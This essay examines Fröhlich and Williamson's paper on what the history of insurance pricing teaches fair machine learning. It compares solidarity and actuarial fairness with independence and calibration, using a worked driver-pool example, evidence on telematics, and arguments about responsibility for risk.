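# Robert C. Williamson and Christian Fröhlich on insurance and fair machine learning

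## The paper and the history of insurance it draws on

In *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Christian Fröhlich and Robert C. Williamson argue that people who build predictive models can learn much from the long dispute over fair insurance prices. An insurer setting a driver's premium and a bank predicting whether a borrower will default both judge one person by the records of many others. Fröhlich and Williamson think the fairness of this judgement depends on who should be responsible for which risks, which a mathematical definition of fairness cannot settle alone.

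Machine learning means fitting a computer model to past cases to predict new ones. As lenders and courts began to use such models, a field called fair machine learning developed, and much of its work is on statistical conditions that predictions should meet. Fröhlich and Williamson match two of these conditions, calibration and independence, to two old ideas of a fair insurance price.

Fröhlich wrote the paper as a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen in Germany. He worked with Williamson from 2021 to 2025 and has since moved to short-term electricity trading, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. Williamson had spent most of his career in Canberra before he took up Tübingen's chair for the foundations of machine learning systems in spring 2021, as Cyber Valley announced in *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen*.

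The university library lists the first version, a preprint of 26 June 2023 subtitled "Responsibility, Performativity and Aggregates", as Williamson and Fröhlich (2023). A prediction, price or category is performative if it can change the people and the world it describes. In a revision of 23 January 2024, Williamson and Fröhlich dropped the subtitle, moved performativity to an appendix and named only two themes, responsibility and the tension between aggregates and individuals. They apparently moved performativity to save space, since they still call it "a central and unifying theme" in the appendix. The published version, Williamson and Fröhlich (2024), came out on 5 June 2024 in the proceedings of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Fröhlich's dissertation, *Imprecise Probabilities in Machine Learning* (2025), is mostly a mathematical study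 of uncertainty that a single exact probability cannot capture, but Part III returns to the links between fairness in insurance and in machine learning.

### How a risk pool works

Suppose 100,000 households insure their houses against fire. Each house would cost €100,000 to rebuild and has a 1 in 100 chance of burning down this year. Nobody can say which houses will burn, but if the fires are independent of one another, the number will almost certainly be close to 1,000, because chance variations tend to cancel out in a large group (the law of large numbers). The households can therefore cover the expected losses by paying €1,000 each. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, this payment is the premium, and the households who pay it form a risk pool.

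Now suppose half the houses have thatched roofs and a 1.5% chance of burning, while the tiled half have a 0.5% chance. A flat premium of €1,000 still covers the losses, but each tiled household pays €500 more than its expected loss and each thatched household pays €500 less. Solidarity is the principle that members contribute equally, whatever their risk. Actuarial fairness requires each person's premium to equal their expected loss, which in practice means the average loss of their risk group. Here that is €500 for tile and €1,500 for thatch.

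Even when the price depends on the roof, households whose thatched houses survive still pay for the thatched houses that burn. This is chance solidarity, which spreads losses from bad luck among people with the same expected loss. In risk solidarity, people at low risk subsidise people at high risk. Fröhlich and Williamson take this distinction from the insurance scholars Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko, and grant that it is rough.

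Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, express the same division as a formula. If Y is a household's loss and Θ stands for everything that would characterise its risk, then

Var[Y] = E[Var[Y | Θ]] + Var[E[Y | Θ]].

The left side is the total variation in losses. The term E[Var[Y | Θ]] is the part that is still due to luck once Θ is known, and the insurer carries it. The term Var[E[Y | Θ]] is the part that policyholders carry through differences in premium. In the roof example above, this second part is about a quarter of one per cent of the total. Raising the price for thatch from €1,000 to €1,500 matters a great deal to people with thatched roofs, but almost all the variation in losses stays in the pool. Real insurers never know Θ, as Barry and Charpentier stress, and can only approximate it by sorting people into classes.

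### Equal shares in the welfare state

Fröhlich and Williamson divide the history of insurance into three modes. For each, they ask how insurers know a risk, what counts as fair and who bears responsibility. Their account of the welfare state relies on the French scholar François Ewald, whose *L'État providence* (1986) describes how governments came to insure workers against accidents.

Liberal thinkers before the welfare state presumed that an accident was somebody's fault. When a worker was injured, a trial was supposed to determine who was at fault, and that party bore the cost. The poor and the unlucky had to hope for charity. Industrial accidents multiplied between roughly 1870 and 1910, and it became clear that the yearly totals were regular, even though nobody could predict which worker would lose a hand. That regularity made it possible to treat accidents as a cost of industrial life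 and to spread that cost over everyone.

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, laid some of the intellectual groundwork. Astronomers average many noisy measurements of a star's position because they believe it has one true position. An average of people's heights summarizes them but doesn't estimate any such true value. Quetelet treated averages over people as if they were like the astronomers' averages, so that actual people became imperfect copies of an "average man" to whom one could attribute rates of birth, death and accident. Statistics of this sort also made insurance respectable. Before that, in eighteenth-century London, people had gambled by buying policies on the lives of celebrities.

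In this mode, insurers know risk only for the population as a whole. Since everybody is equally ignorant of who will suffer, equal contributions seem fair, and the collective takes responsibility for what happens to its members.

### One price for each risk group

The second mode comes from neoclassical economics, which models people as rational and averse to risk, and insurers as indifferent to it. Fröhlich and Williamson trace the modern formulation of actuarial fairness to a 1963 article on medical care by the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Economists can use the term purely as a technical description, but insurers also use it as a moral defence. That defence goes back to Aristotle's principle of treating equals equally and unequals unequally, with "equal" now meaning equal in risk. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, still argues that people with similar risk profiles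 pay similar premiums, and that charging different profiles differently "is not the same as discrimination".

In this mode, insurers know the average loss of a group. An actuary picks some variables, ignores the rest, and treats everyone in a resulting class as alike. Each class now has its own version of Quetelet's average man, and solidarity continues within each class as before. Fröhlich and Williamson write that until about the 1970s, nobody took actuarial fairness to require more than this.

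The paper uses "responsibilization" to mean holding people responsible for a risk, above all by making them bear its cost, whether or not they are morally responsible for it. Charging households with thatched roofs more is an example. Economists had reasons for doing this that involve no blame, such as the worry that low-risk customers will leave a pool that overcharges them.

Pricing by group long predates Arrow. Barry and Charpentier cite a Kansas regulator who in 1909 called a rate fair if it treated similar people in the same way. They also report that in 1884 Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge black and white customers different premiums. Frederick L. Hoffman, backed by the insurer Prudential, replied in 1896 with a book of mortality statistics. He argued that equal rates would be statistically inequitable, so insurers could obey the law only by refusing black customers altogether.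 This is essentially the argument from actuarial fairness, and Hoffman made it in decades when, on Ewald's account, solidarity was on the rise in industrial countries.

### A price for each person

From the late 1970s, feminist groups in the United States, most prominently the National Organization for Women, campaigned against the use of sex in setting premiums. They objected to group pricing itself, under which each woman was charged as an average woman, and asked insurers to look more closely at individual risk. In car insurance, Barry and Charpentier report, plaintiffs argued that women's claims cost less because women drove fewer miles, and that sex was only a poor proxy for mileage.

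The courts partly agreed. In *Norris* (1983), a case on retirement benefits, the US Supreme Court held that even a true generalisation about a class "cannot justify class-based treatment". A pension plan could not pay a woman less each month on the ground that women as a class live longer. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice sharply restricted pricing by sex across the European Union. An opinion in that case, which Barry and Charpentier quote, likened sex to race as something a person cannot influence, and cited diet, work and sport as influences on lifespan.

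Fröhlich and Williamson see these rulings as a push towards personalised insurance, because insurers that may not use sex to set premiums have reason to look for data on what people do. In telematics, a device in the car or an app on the phone records speed, braking and other driving behaviour, and the insurer adjusts the premium accordingly. Some health insurers offer discounts and rewards to customers who wear fitness trackers. The ideal of personalised insurance is a "group of one", in which each person pays for exactly their own risk. Fröhlich and Williamson call this perfect actuarial fairness and regard it as a utopia. Lemonade, an American insurer, describes much the same aim, with each customer contributing "in direct proportion to the risk they represent".

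Pricing car insurance by how people drive brings back the idea of individual responsibility. A driver can choose to brake gently, so one who brakes hard seems to deserve the higher price. Williamson and Fröhlich cite research on how insurers came to say car "crash" instead of "accident", a change that implies somebody was at fault.

Williamson and Fröhlich do not discuss the fact that the reasoning in *Norris* was individualist but its effect was partly solidaristic. If women live longer and draw the same monthly pension, the men in the plan subsidise them. Banning a rating variable creates risk solidarity between the groups it distinguishes, at least until the insurer finds a proxy for it.

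Williamson and Fröhlich also report a fear among scholars that personal pricing, taken far enough, turns insurance into private saving. Two drivers with the same small chance of a ruinous crash still gain by pooling, however accurately the insurer prices their risk, which counts against the strong form of this fear. The worry that personal pricing will exclude people is better founded, since those at highest risk may be unable to afford an accurate price.

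Fröhlich and Williamson deny that the three modes form a "linear historic progression", although their heading for the third is "The Climax". They point out that health care systems still tend to follow the logic of the welfare state, while private insurers price by group.

### How far personalised pricing has gone

Barry and Charpentier wrote in 2022 that actuaries "have not fundamentally changed their practice". They said pricing models looked much the same and new products had rarely got past the pilot stage, but people increasingly took a fair price to mean one based on their own behaviour.

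Telematics in car insurance has moved beyond pilots. More than 21 million American policyholders shared telematics data with their insurer in 2024, according to industry research reported by the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Sharing data is not the same as paying a personal price, though. The best evidence on prices comes from a regulator, the Maryland Insurance Administration, which surveyed 18 insurers with about 81% of the state's car insurance market for its *Telematics Survey Report* (2025). Sixteen of them ran telematics programmes, which covered 13.23% of those sixteen insurers' policies in 2023, up from 9.49% in 2021.

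The details of the Maryland programmes look rather unlike a group of one. Almost all the programmes were voluntary, and state law, with a few exceptions, forbids insurers to make monitoring a condition of cover. Thirteen of the 16 insurers assessed the data at renewal, and with many of them a driver's score then stayed fixed until the driver asked for fresh monitoring, whereas Fröhlich and Williamson describe the telematics premium as continuously adjusted to behaviour. If only one driver on a policy took part, most insurers gave the others a neutral score and averaged the scores. Changes in score raised the premium at renewal for 23.6% of participating policies in 2023 and lowered it for about 31%. The rest saw no change, but the regulator says this share is inflated because some customers who joined that year had not yet reached a renewal.

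The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, concludes more bluntly from the Maryland survey that insurers collect all this information and still price by credit score and other characteristics unrelated to driving. If so, telematics adds one more factor to a price that group membership already largely determines.

Figures from elsewhere measure different things. In a LendingTree survey, 26% of American drivers said they were in a telematics programme, twice the share that insurers recorded in Maryland. In Italy, about one in five motor liability contracts used telematics at the end of 2022, according to Insurance Europe. In Britain, Life Insurance International reports that 14.4% of people aged 18 to 24 have usage-based or pay-as-you-go cover, compared with 2.8% of those older. The Irish Times' *Monitored driving can knock thousands off motor insurance costs* (2026) recommends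 monitoring especially to young drivers, first-time drivers and newcomers to Ireland, who often face punitive prices.

These customers fare worst under the group price, and they let the insurer monitor them in the hope of paying less. Swift (2026) reports in *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour* that senior British motor underwriters disagreed in June 2026 about whether the monitoring also improves these customers' driving. Personalised pricing has become an ordinary option in car insurance, but it supplements group pricing rather than replacing it, so the observation from 2022 is only partly out of date.

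### A pool that needs both ideas of fairness

The Affordable Care Act bars American health insurers from using fitness tracker data to adjust premiums, as Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues (2026) note in *That's not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance*. Their study is about home insurance, and in it they test a different part of the history, the habit of treating solidarity and actuarial fairness as opposites.

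For four years they followed a not-for-profit national insurance pool for homes at high risk of disaster, which they call "Fair Inc". It was set up under legislation in a country they do not name. They held 69 interviews, 38 with people at Fair Inc and 31 with insurers, brokers, officials and other outsiders, and collected 238 documents. Before the pool existed, insurers had learned to pinpoint dangerous locations and charged more to insure homes there. One interviewee at Fair Inc recalled risk-based premiums of $35,000 to $50,000 a year on a $350,000 home, and said "nobody is actually going to pay it".

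Under the scheme, an insurer can pass such a home on to Fair Inc at a fixed price based on the home's value, not its disaster risk. A small levy on all home insurance policies pays for the subsidy. This is a straightforward form of risk solidarity, and according to Fair Inc, eight in ten of these customers saved at least half their premium. But the law also requires Fair Inc to return the market to risk-based prices by a set date and then withdraw. To prepare for this, it pays for homes damaged by floods and other disasters to be rebuilt stronger than before, presses the government to invest in defences, and helps insurers improve their risk models.

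Chalkias and colleagues conclude that the two principles form a "duality" in which they conflict but also depend on each other. Their best evidence is how insurers decide which homes to pass to the pool. One insurer described an algorithm that estimates the flood cost of each policy and compares it with Fair Inc's fixed price. If the flood cost is higher, the insurer passes the home on. Insurers here use an actuarial calculation to find the people whom solidarity should help.

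That supports a point Fröhlich and Williamson make only in passing. They write that ignorance of individual risks has historically favoured sharing them, and that better knowledge has made it easier to hold individuals responsible, though nothing forces anyone to do so. Fair Inc is a working example of an institution that learns more about who is at risk and charges those people less.

The word "duality" may overstate what the case shows, however. The study covers only one case, and the researchers checked their emerging findings with Fair Inc's own executives, who had good reason to like the idea that their two missions fit together. Much of the reconciliation also comes from applying the two principles in different places and at different times. Insurers do the risk-based calculation, households pay the solidaristic price, and risk-based prices return later. The premium for any one house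 in any one year still either rises with the flood risk or doesn't. Probably the most useful finding in the study is that stronger houses and better defences narrow the gap between the two prices by reducing the risk itself, but they cannot close it everywhere. A government official told the researchers that where no such measure can reduce the danger, cover will become unaffordable again once prices reflect risk.

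## Two ideas of a fair premium and their counterparts in machine learning

Fröhlich and Williamson pair solidarity with independence, and actuarial fairness with calibration. To make the pairing exact, they describe both fields with the same symbols. X is a person's recorded features, such as age or mileage. Y is the outcome, which in their simplified setting is 1 if an accident or a default happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ŷ is the model's prediction, a number between 0 and 1. S is a sensitive feature such as sex or migrant background, which they treat as part of X. In insurance, Y is the loss and Ŷ is the premium, so a predicted accident probability of 9% means a premium of 0.09 for cover against a loss of one unit.

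Take an invented pool of 1,000 drivers, each of whom loses 1 unit in an accident. Group A has 400 low-mileage drivers with an accident rate of 3% and 200 high-mileage drivers with a rate of 9%. Group B has 100 low-mileage drivers at 6% and 300 high-mileage drivers at 18%. If accidents happen at exactly these rates, there are 90 claims, 30 of them from A and 60 from B. The insurer could raise the 90 units in at least four ways:

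| Drivers | Number | Claims | Flat premium | Premium by group | Premium by mileage | Premium by group and mileage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low mileage | 400 | 12 | 9% | 5% | 3.6% | 3% |
| A, high mileage | 200 | 18 | 9% | 5% | 14.4% | 9% |
| B, low mileage | 100 | 6 | 9% | 15% | 3.6% | 6% |
| B, high mileage | 300 | 54 | 9% | 15% | 14.4% | 18% |
| Units moved from A to B | | | 24 | 0 | 13.2 | 0 |

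### Independence

A model satisfies independence if Ŷ is statistically independent of S, which means premiums have the same distribution in every group. The flat premium of 9% meets this condition. Under this premium, group A pays 54 units and claims 30, so 24 units go to group B.

An insurer can also satisfy independence without a flat premium, for example by charging a randomly chosen half of each group 6% and the other half 12%. Group A would still pay 54 units. Every price list that satisfies independence and raises exactly 90 units transfers the same 24 units between the groups, because the average premium in each group has to be 9%. Independence therefore fixes the transfer between the groups but leaves open how the premiums are divided within each group, which makes it a much weaker requirement than solidarity in the sense of equal contributions.

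Fröhlich and Williamson get from one to the other by requiring independence for more and more groups. They prove that if independence holds for every possible group of people, everyone pays the same. The proof needs only groups with one member. If any driver pays 9%, then in the group that consists of her alone, 100% of members pay 9%. Independence requires the same share in the whole pool, so everyone pays 9%.

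### Calibration

Calibration by groups requires

E[Y | S = s, Ŷ = ŷ] = ŷ

for every group s and every premium ŷ. Among the members of a group who pay a given premium, the average loss must equal that premium. Charging A 5% and B 15% meets the condition, and so does charging the four rates in the last column of the table. Pricing by mileage alone fails it, since the low-mileage drivers who pay 3.6% have an accident rate of 3% in A and 6% in B.

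Fröhlich and Williamson also use a broader definition. Choose any collection of groups, and require for each group G that

E[Ŷ(X) − Y | X ∈ G] = 0.

For an insurer, this means that each group's premiums cover its own claims. If the whole pool is the only group, the insurer must collect enough in premiums to pay everyone's claims, which actuaries call global balance.

On its own, the broader definition permits almost any premium within a group. The insurer could charge A's 400 low-mileage drivers 7.5% and cover the 200 high-mileage drivers for free. That raises 30 units, which equals group A's claims, so the condition holds for A. Calibration by groups rules this out, because the drivers paying 7.5% have accidents only 3% of the time.

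The gap in the broader definition closes if we also assume that everyone in a group pays the same. Suppose the groups form a partition, so each person belongs to exactly one. Fröhlich and Williamson define the actuarially fair premium for a person with features x as the average loss of that person's group, E[Y | X ∈ Gₓ]. Their Proposition 4.5 states that this premium is calibrated for the chosen groups, and that any other calibrated premium must vary inside at least one of them. If all members of a group pay the same amount and the group covers its own claims, that amount can only be the group's average loss. Many other calibrated premiums, such as the absurd 7.5% one, are not actuarially fair.

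The partition alone determines how much such a premium differs between people. With a single group, the "actuarially fair" premium is 9% for everyone, which is full solidarity, and Fröhlich and Williamson concede that the label is then "some abuse of naming". With two groups, it is 5% and 15%. With the finest partition that the recorded features allow, each person pays E[Y | X = x], which is perfect actuarial fairness. Whether that number is the person's own risk is a separate dispute. An insurer with perfect foresight could go further and charge the 90 drivers who are going to crash 1 unit each and the others nothing. This would not be insurance, although the prices would be calibrated for every choice of groups.

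With more and finer groups, the calibration requirement allows premiums to differ more, while the independence requirement makes them more uniform. It makes little sense to ask whether a price is calibrated without specifying the groups.

### Why both cannot hold for unequal groups

If a premium satisfies both calibration by groups and independence, then for every group s

E[Y | S = s] = E[Ŷ | S = s] = E[Ŷ].

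Calibration implies the left equality, and independence implies the right one. If both hold, every group must have the same average loss. In the driver pool the averages are 5% and 15%, so the insurer cannot satisfy both criteria, even with better data.

Fröhlich and Williamson remark that recent impossibility theorems in machine learning are "not as surprising" once one knows this old tension in insurance. The theorem they cite, from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) by Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns a different pair of criteria. It describes a conflict between calibration and balance in the errors, and does not involve independence. Balance in the errors requires the average score to be the same in each group among people who turn out to have the outcome, and also among people who turn out not to have it.

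Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both are the same in every group. In a group where a share p has the outcome, calibration makes the average score equal to p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Two groups with different values of p give two different lines, which cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect. Imperfect prediction therefore breaks at least one of the conditions. For example, even with the finest prices in the driver pool, people who have no accident pay 4.9% on average in A and 14.7% in B.

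Perfect foresight would resolve this conflict but not the one between calibration and independence. If only the drivers who crash pay, there are no errors, but group B still pays three times as much per head as group A. Fröhlich and Williamson's remark is therefore a loose analogy. The analogy has some merit, though, because a completely flat premium satisfies error balance, since everybody pays 9% whether or not they later claim. A flat premium is the purest form of solidarity, and it also meets independence but fails calibration by groups.

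### The case for calibration in private insurance

Fröhlich and Williamson tie the choice between the two criteria to responsibility for risk, but Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, think the choice is fairly clear for private insurance. They see private insurance as a trade for mutual advantage, which produces chance solidarity by itself, and they assume that nobody is owed risk solidarity in such a trade.

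Given that assumption, independence is ruled out, because it amounts to risk solidarity whenever groups differ in average risk. Baumann and Loi add an argument from Aristotle's principle, which they too apply to equal risks. Suppose one group has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, and another has the reverse. If equal risks must pay equal premiums and the two groups must pay the same on average, low and high risks have to pay the same. But an insurer that charges everyone one price will lose its low-risk customers unless the state compels them to stay. They conclude that independence must be given up, because treating like risks alike is the older and more intuitive idea. They also reject error balance, because it compares people by whether they went on to claim, and the point of insurance is that premiums should not depend on that.

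What they defend is sufficiency. A premium satisfies it if

E[Y | Ŷ = ŷ, S = s] is the same for every group s,

so that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. Calibration by groups adds that these expected claims must equal the premium. Baumann and Loi leave this out so that insurers can charge above cost, provided they do so equally. Their argument compares insurance to bread. If women and men both pay $800 a year but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the men are getting twice the cover for their money, much as if a baker gave them two loaves for the price of one.

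Baumann and Loi test the criterion on a public dataset of 678,013 French motor liability policies. They fit a standard pricing model that leaves out the car's age, and compare drivers of cars under ten years old with drivers of older ones. Among people paying similar premiums, the model systematically overcharges those with newer cars. When Baumann and Loi add the car's age to the model, the systematic difference disappears and the predictions improve slightly. As with the mileage-only prices in the driver pool, leaving a feature out of a model can make its prices less fair by this standard. Baumann and Loi warn that adding the missing feature may not solve the problem with other data.

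Sufficiency protects customers less than the bread comparison suggests. Suppose the insurer swaps the group premiums, charging A 15% and B 5%. Nobody in A then pays the same premium as anybody in B, so there are no customers to compare and sufficiency holds trivially, even though group A pays three times its expected loss. Calibration by groups is stronger and would rule out these premiums, which is a reason to prefer it even if insurers need some allowance for costs and profit.

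The argument also depends mostly on its premise about private insurance. Baumann and Loi acknowledge this and accept that health insurance may call for risk solidarity. But their test case is motor liability cover, which drivers in most countries must buy by law, so low-risk drivers can't simply go without. They can switch to a cheaper insurer, which means a single company still can't charge everyone the same price on its own, but a legislator could impose the same rule on all insurers. The argument is therefore strong against asking one competing insurer to satisfy independence, but much weaker against a law that binds the whole market.

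Actuaries have begun to take up the proposal. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) uses Baumann and Loi's version of sufficiency. It also cites a result close to the one proved above, that if a premium satisfies both independence and the strict form of sufficiency, the loss must also be independent of the sensitive feature.

### Prices between the two ends

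Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, propose a parameter, α, that lets a regulator choose a position between the two extremes. They sort customers into risk classes by their non-sensitive features and require that, within each class, the lowest premium be at least a fraction α of the highest. At α = 0 the insurer may differentiate fully by the sensitive feature, and at α = 1 everyone in a class pays the same.

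In the driver pool, mileage defines the classes. B's accident rate is twice A's in both classes, so any α up to 0.5 changes nothing. At α = 1, the premiums match the table's mileage-only column, which transfers 13.2 units from A to B, a little over half of what independence would transfer. Zhang and colleagues call this setting "solidarity", but it pools risk only across the sensitive feature. High-mileage drivers still pay four times as much as low-mileage ones, which is far from the equal contributions of the welfare state.

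They also require the premiums from each class to cover at least its expected losses. Some fair-pricing methods don't ensure this. One well-known method, compared with others in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026), charges each person an average of what they would pay as a member of each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the whole pool. In the driver example, that gives 4.2% for low mileage and 12.6% for high mileage. The insurer takes in 84 units and owes 90, because B's drivers make up more of the high-mileage class than of the pool. It would have to raise every price by about 7% to break even. Zhang and colleagues found shortfalls from this method in simulated data and in a health insurance dataset.

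Boonen and colleagues also examined who subsidises whom. They used two motor insurance datasets, one of 100,000 policies and one of 17,001, to compare several fairness methods with a benchmark model that used all the data, including gender. In the larger dataset, a machine learning benchmark charged women on average 74% of what it charged men. Dropping gender raised the ratio to 89%. A method that also removes the other features' correlation with gender raised it to 95%, but increased prediction error by about 1.5%.

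Within these averages, young women paid more than their benchmark price and young men paid less. Boonen and colleagues suggest that the women in the pool included many elderly drivers, who raised the average risk for women. In the smaller dataset, younger drivers mostly subsidised older drivers of the same gender, and only the method that removes correlations produced a clear subsidy from young women to young men. Such figures are relevant to anyone who favours independence as a form of solidarity, because equal averages for women and men can come at the expense of the women who were cheapest to insure.

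### Insuring the user of a forecast

Williamson has since used actuarial fairness for a purpose unrelated to disputes over customers. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) ask what calibration is for. One answer is that forecasts should come true on average. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Another is that people who act on forecasts should be able to tell in advance how large a loss their mistakes will cause, and Derr and colleagues draw on insurance for this second answer.

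Someone who leaves the umbrella at home whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 30% will sometimes get wet. The expected loss from this habit can be calculated from the forecasts alone. If the forecaster sold insurance against getting wet for a premium equal to that expected loss and broke even in the long run, the forecasts estimated the loss precisely. Derr and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes and a model with finitely many possible predictions, passing this test for every such threshold, with the matching losses from errors, is equivalent to ordinary calibration.

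This gives calibration a clear purpose, but it is no reason to charge groups A and B different premiums. Breaking even shows that a forecaster is reliable on average, and the flat 9% premium passes that test for the pool as a whole because 9% of the people who pay it have accidents. Derr and colleagues treat matching averages within subgroups, which is the broader definition in Fröhlich and Williamson's paper, as a third account separate from both of theirs.

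### Predictions without a budget

The analogy between premiums and predictions is weakest when it comes to money, because premiums must together cover the claims. If group B pays less, group A must pay more or claims go unpaid, so one can calculate exactly how much money a price list moves and from whom. Scores that estimate whether defendants will reoffend don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a court can lower one defendant's score without raising anyone else's. If the lower score is a mistake, the harm falls on someone outside the pool who is hurt after the defendant's release.

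Fröhlich and Williamson note that global balance is a special case of calibration, and models trained to minimise error usually come close to it. A lack of balance makes a model inaccurate, but it can leave an insurer unable to pay claims if premiums are too low. They compare the engineer who builds a model to an insurer who demands a premium for taking on a risk, although the engineer normally bears none of the risk.

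A premium is also itself the treatment a person receives, while a score still needs a decision rule. Drivers with predicted risks of 49% and 51% pay nearly the same premium, but two defendants with those scores can get opposite decisions if the court sets its threshold at 50%. Equal distributions of scores may then matter less than the choice of threshold.

Some uses of prediction resemble insurance more than others. A bank that sets interest rates by predicted default recovers its losses from the borrowers who repay, so it runs something very like a risk pool. An employer with ten vacancies has only ten jobs to offer, so one applicant's gain is another's loss, but this limit on offers does not fix the total of the applicants' scores.

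## When people should pay for their own risk

A high-mileage driver in group B pays 9%, 14.4%, 15% or 18%, depending on the price list. Fairness criteria describe these prices, but the insurer still has to choose one. Since Fröhlich and Williamson base that choice on responsibility, they distinguish four meanings of "responsible".

Suppose a driver brakes too late on a wet road and hits a parked car. She is causally responsible if her late braking caused the crash. Control-based responsibility depends on whether she could have avoided it, for instance by driving more slowly. Moral responsibility depends on whether she deserves blame, and perhaps she doesn't if she was rushing a sick child to hospital. Material responsibility falls on whoever bears the cost. If she has insurance, the other policyholders bear most of it, even if she is responsible in the other three senses.

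When an insurer raises a driver's premium at renewal, she bears more of the cost of her own risk. This is responsibilization, and it can happen without anyone deciding whether she was to blame. The insurer may only have found that people who claim once are more likely to claim again, and it could raise her premium for the same reason after a crash that somebody else caused. Fröhlich and Williamson worry that personalised insurance blurs the distinction between bearing the cost of a risk and being to blame for it, so that a higher price starts to look like a judgment of how someone lives.

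### Causes, control and vampire novels

Fröhlich and Williamson roughly define X as a cause of Y if changing X would change the probability of Y. A person can control a risk through some feature only if the feature causes the risk and the person can change it. Genes cause disease by this definition, but nobody can change their own genes, so nobody can control their risk of disease through them.

A person can also control a feature that has no effect on the risk. The legal scholar Rick Swedloff imagines an insurer who finds that people who like vampire novels take more risks. Readers can give up the novels without changing their risk, and the insurer is probably charging them for something correlated with reading them, such as gender. Ronen Avraham, another legal scholar, therefore wants insurers to use only features that people control and that cause the loss. If a feature merely correlates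 with the loss, the insurer should find the variable behind it, because using the proxy sets the wrong price for everyone who doesn't fit the pattern.

Even a feature that passes both tests can be a problem. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that some features are part of what it means to belong to a social group. For example, if a society treats caring for children as part of being a woman, a lender who penalizes women for career breaks to care for children penalizes them for being women, even though each woman chose to take the break.

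### What people can fairly be asked to do

Fröhlich and Williamson's central argument is that people's responsibility for a risk depends on which actions we may justifiably demand of them, given how much of a burden those actions would be. Personalised prices are usually defended on the grounds that people control the risk and so may be charged for it. Fröhlich and Williamson accept that control is partly a matter of fact, since a driver can slow down and nobody can swap their genes. But they think control is the wrong test of responsibility, because an action that lowers the risk may be easy for one person and very hard for another. Claims data cannot show what we may demand of someone, because that is a question of distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share out benefits and burdens.

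Data can help more with such questions than this suggests. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a study of pretrial detention by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short stays so bad that Stevenson and Mayson concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who meet that standard. The survey narrowed a moral question considerably, but only for those who already accept that people's own trade-offs should decide it. Similar surveys could estimate how hard it is to give up smoking, but somebody would still have to decide whether that hardship should lower a smoker's premium.

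The argument works best for a house in an earthquake zone. The owner can move, but moving might take much of what she has, while a rich neighbour could do it easily. Both control where they live, but it seems unfair to expect the same of both. By this reasoning, a society could subsidise people who already live in the zone and charge the full price to anyone who builds there from now on, since a newcomer can usually build elsewhere for much less.

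Smoking is a more awkward case. People knew in the 1960s that smokers die substantially earlier, but life insurers didn't widely charge them more until the 1980s, when smoking had become less acceptable. Knowing about the risk was evidently not enough to make insurers charge for it. It is less clear whether the delay shows that control is a moral question, because the public may simply have been slow to admit a fact about smokers' choices. Better evidence for that view is that quitting is harder for some people than others, particularly those with a genetic disposition to addiction.

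The philosopher Norman Daniels compared this long indulgence towards smokers with the treatment of people with HIV, whom health insurers widely refused to cover in the name of actuarial fairness. Daniels suspected that homophobia and hostility to drug users played a part. He may well be right, but the infection was then usually fatal and expensive to treat, so an unprejudiced insurer would also have had a reason to refuse. And even if a person could once have avoided the virus, they can't get rid of it afterwards to lower their premium.

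People don't choose their genes, so it seems clear that they shouldn't pay for genetic risk, and some countries tightly restrict insurers' use of genetic information. According to the sociologist Ine Van Hoyweghen, this protection has had the side effect of helping to justify charging people for their "lifestyle", which looks freely chosen by comparison. But lack of control can't be the whole reason for protecting genes. Nobody controls their age either, and car insurers charge young drivers far more than middle-aged ones. Either those prices are unfair, or something other than control justifies them.

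### Reasons that involve no blame

Economists give two such reasons, adverse selection and moral hazard. Fröhlich and Williamson acknowledge both but leave the details to an appendix, even though the two together are the most serious objection to the argument about control.

Adverse selection happens when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. If drivers in the flat-premium example know their accident rates and drop out once the premium exceeds one and a half times their expected loss, Group A's 400 low-mileage drivers leave first, at the initial premium of 9%. The other 600 make 78 claims, so the premium has to rise to 13%. At that price B's low-mileage drivers leave, and the premium rises to 14.4%. Then A's high-mileage drivers leave. The 300 who remain pay 18%, the same as they would have paid under the finest price list, and 700 drivers have no insurance. Competition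 can have the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues list both competition and solvency among insurers' reasons for pricing by risk.

Nobody can leave a compulsory pool, which fully answers the objection when there is a single public insurer. But when companies compete, each has a reason to attract low-risk customers, for instance by choosing where to advertise, even if the law binds them all to the same pricing rule.

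Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care. Someone with burglary cover has less reason to buy an alarm, and critics of public health insurance complain that it leads to more visits to the doctor. The legal scholar Tom Baker asks what is wrong with letting people see a doctor when they feel the need. A price that rises with risky behaviour gives people a reason to be careful. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that this only works for risks people can control, so it can't justify charging for genes or age. It doesn't justify setting premiums by group either, since a driver in group B who pays 15% whatever she does saves nothing by driving less.

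But moral hazard presupposes only that people can in fact control their risk. If a high premium gets people to leave an earthquake zone, it reduces losses whether or not it was fair to expect them to go. The argument about control defeats the claim that people deserve to pay for whatever they can change, but not the claim that charging them reduces losses. A legislator would have to weigh that benefit against the unfairness.

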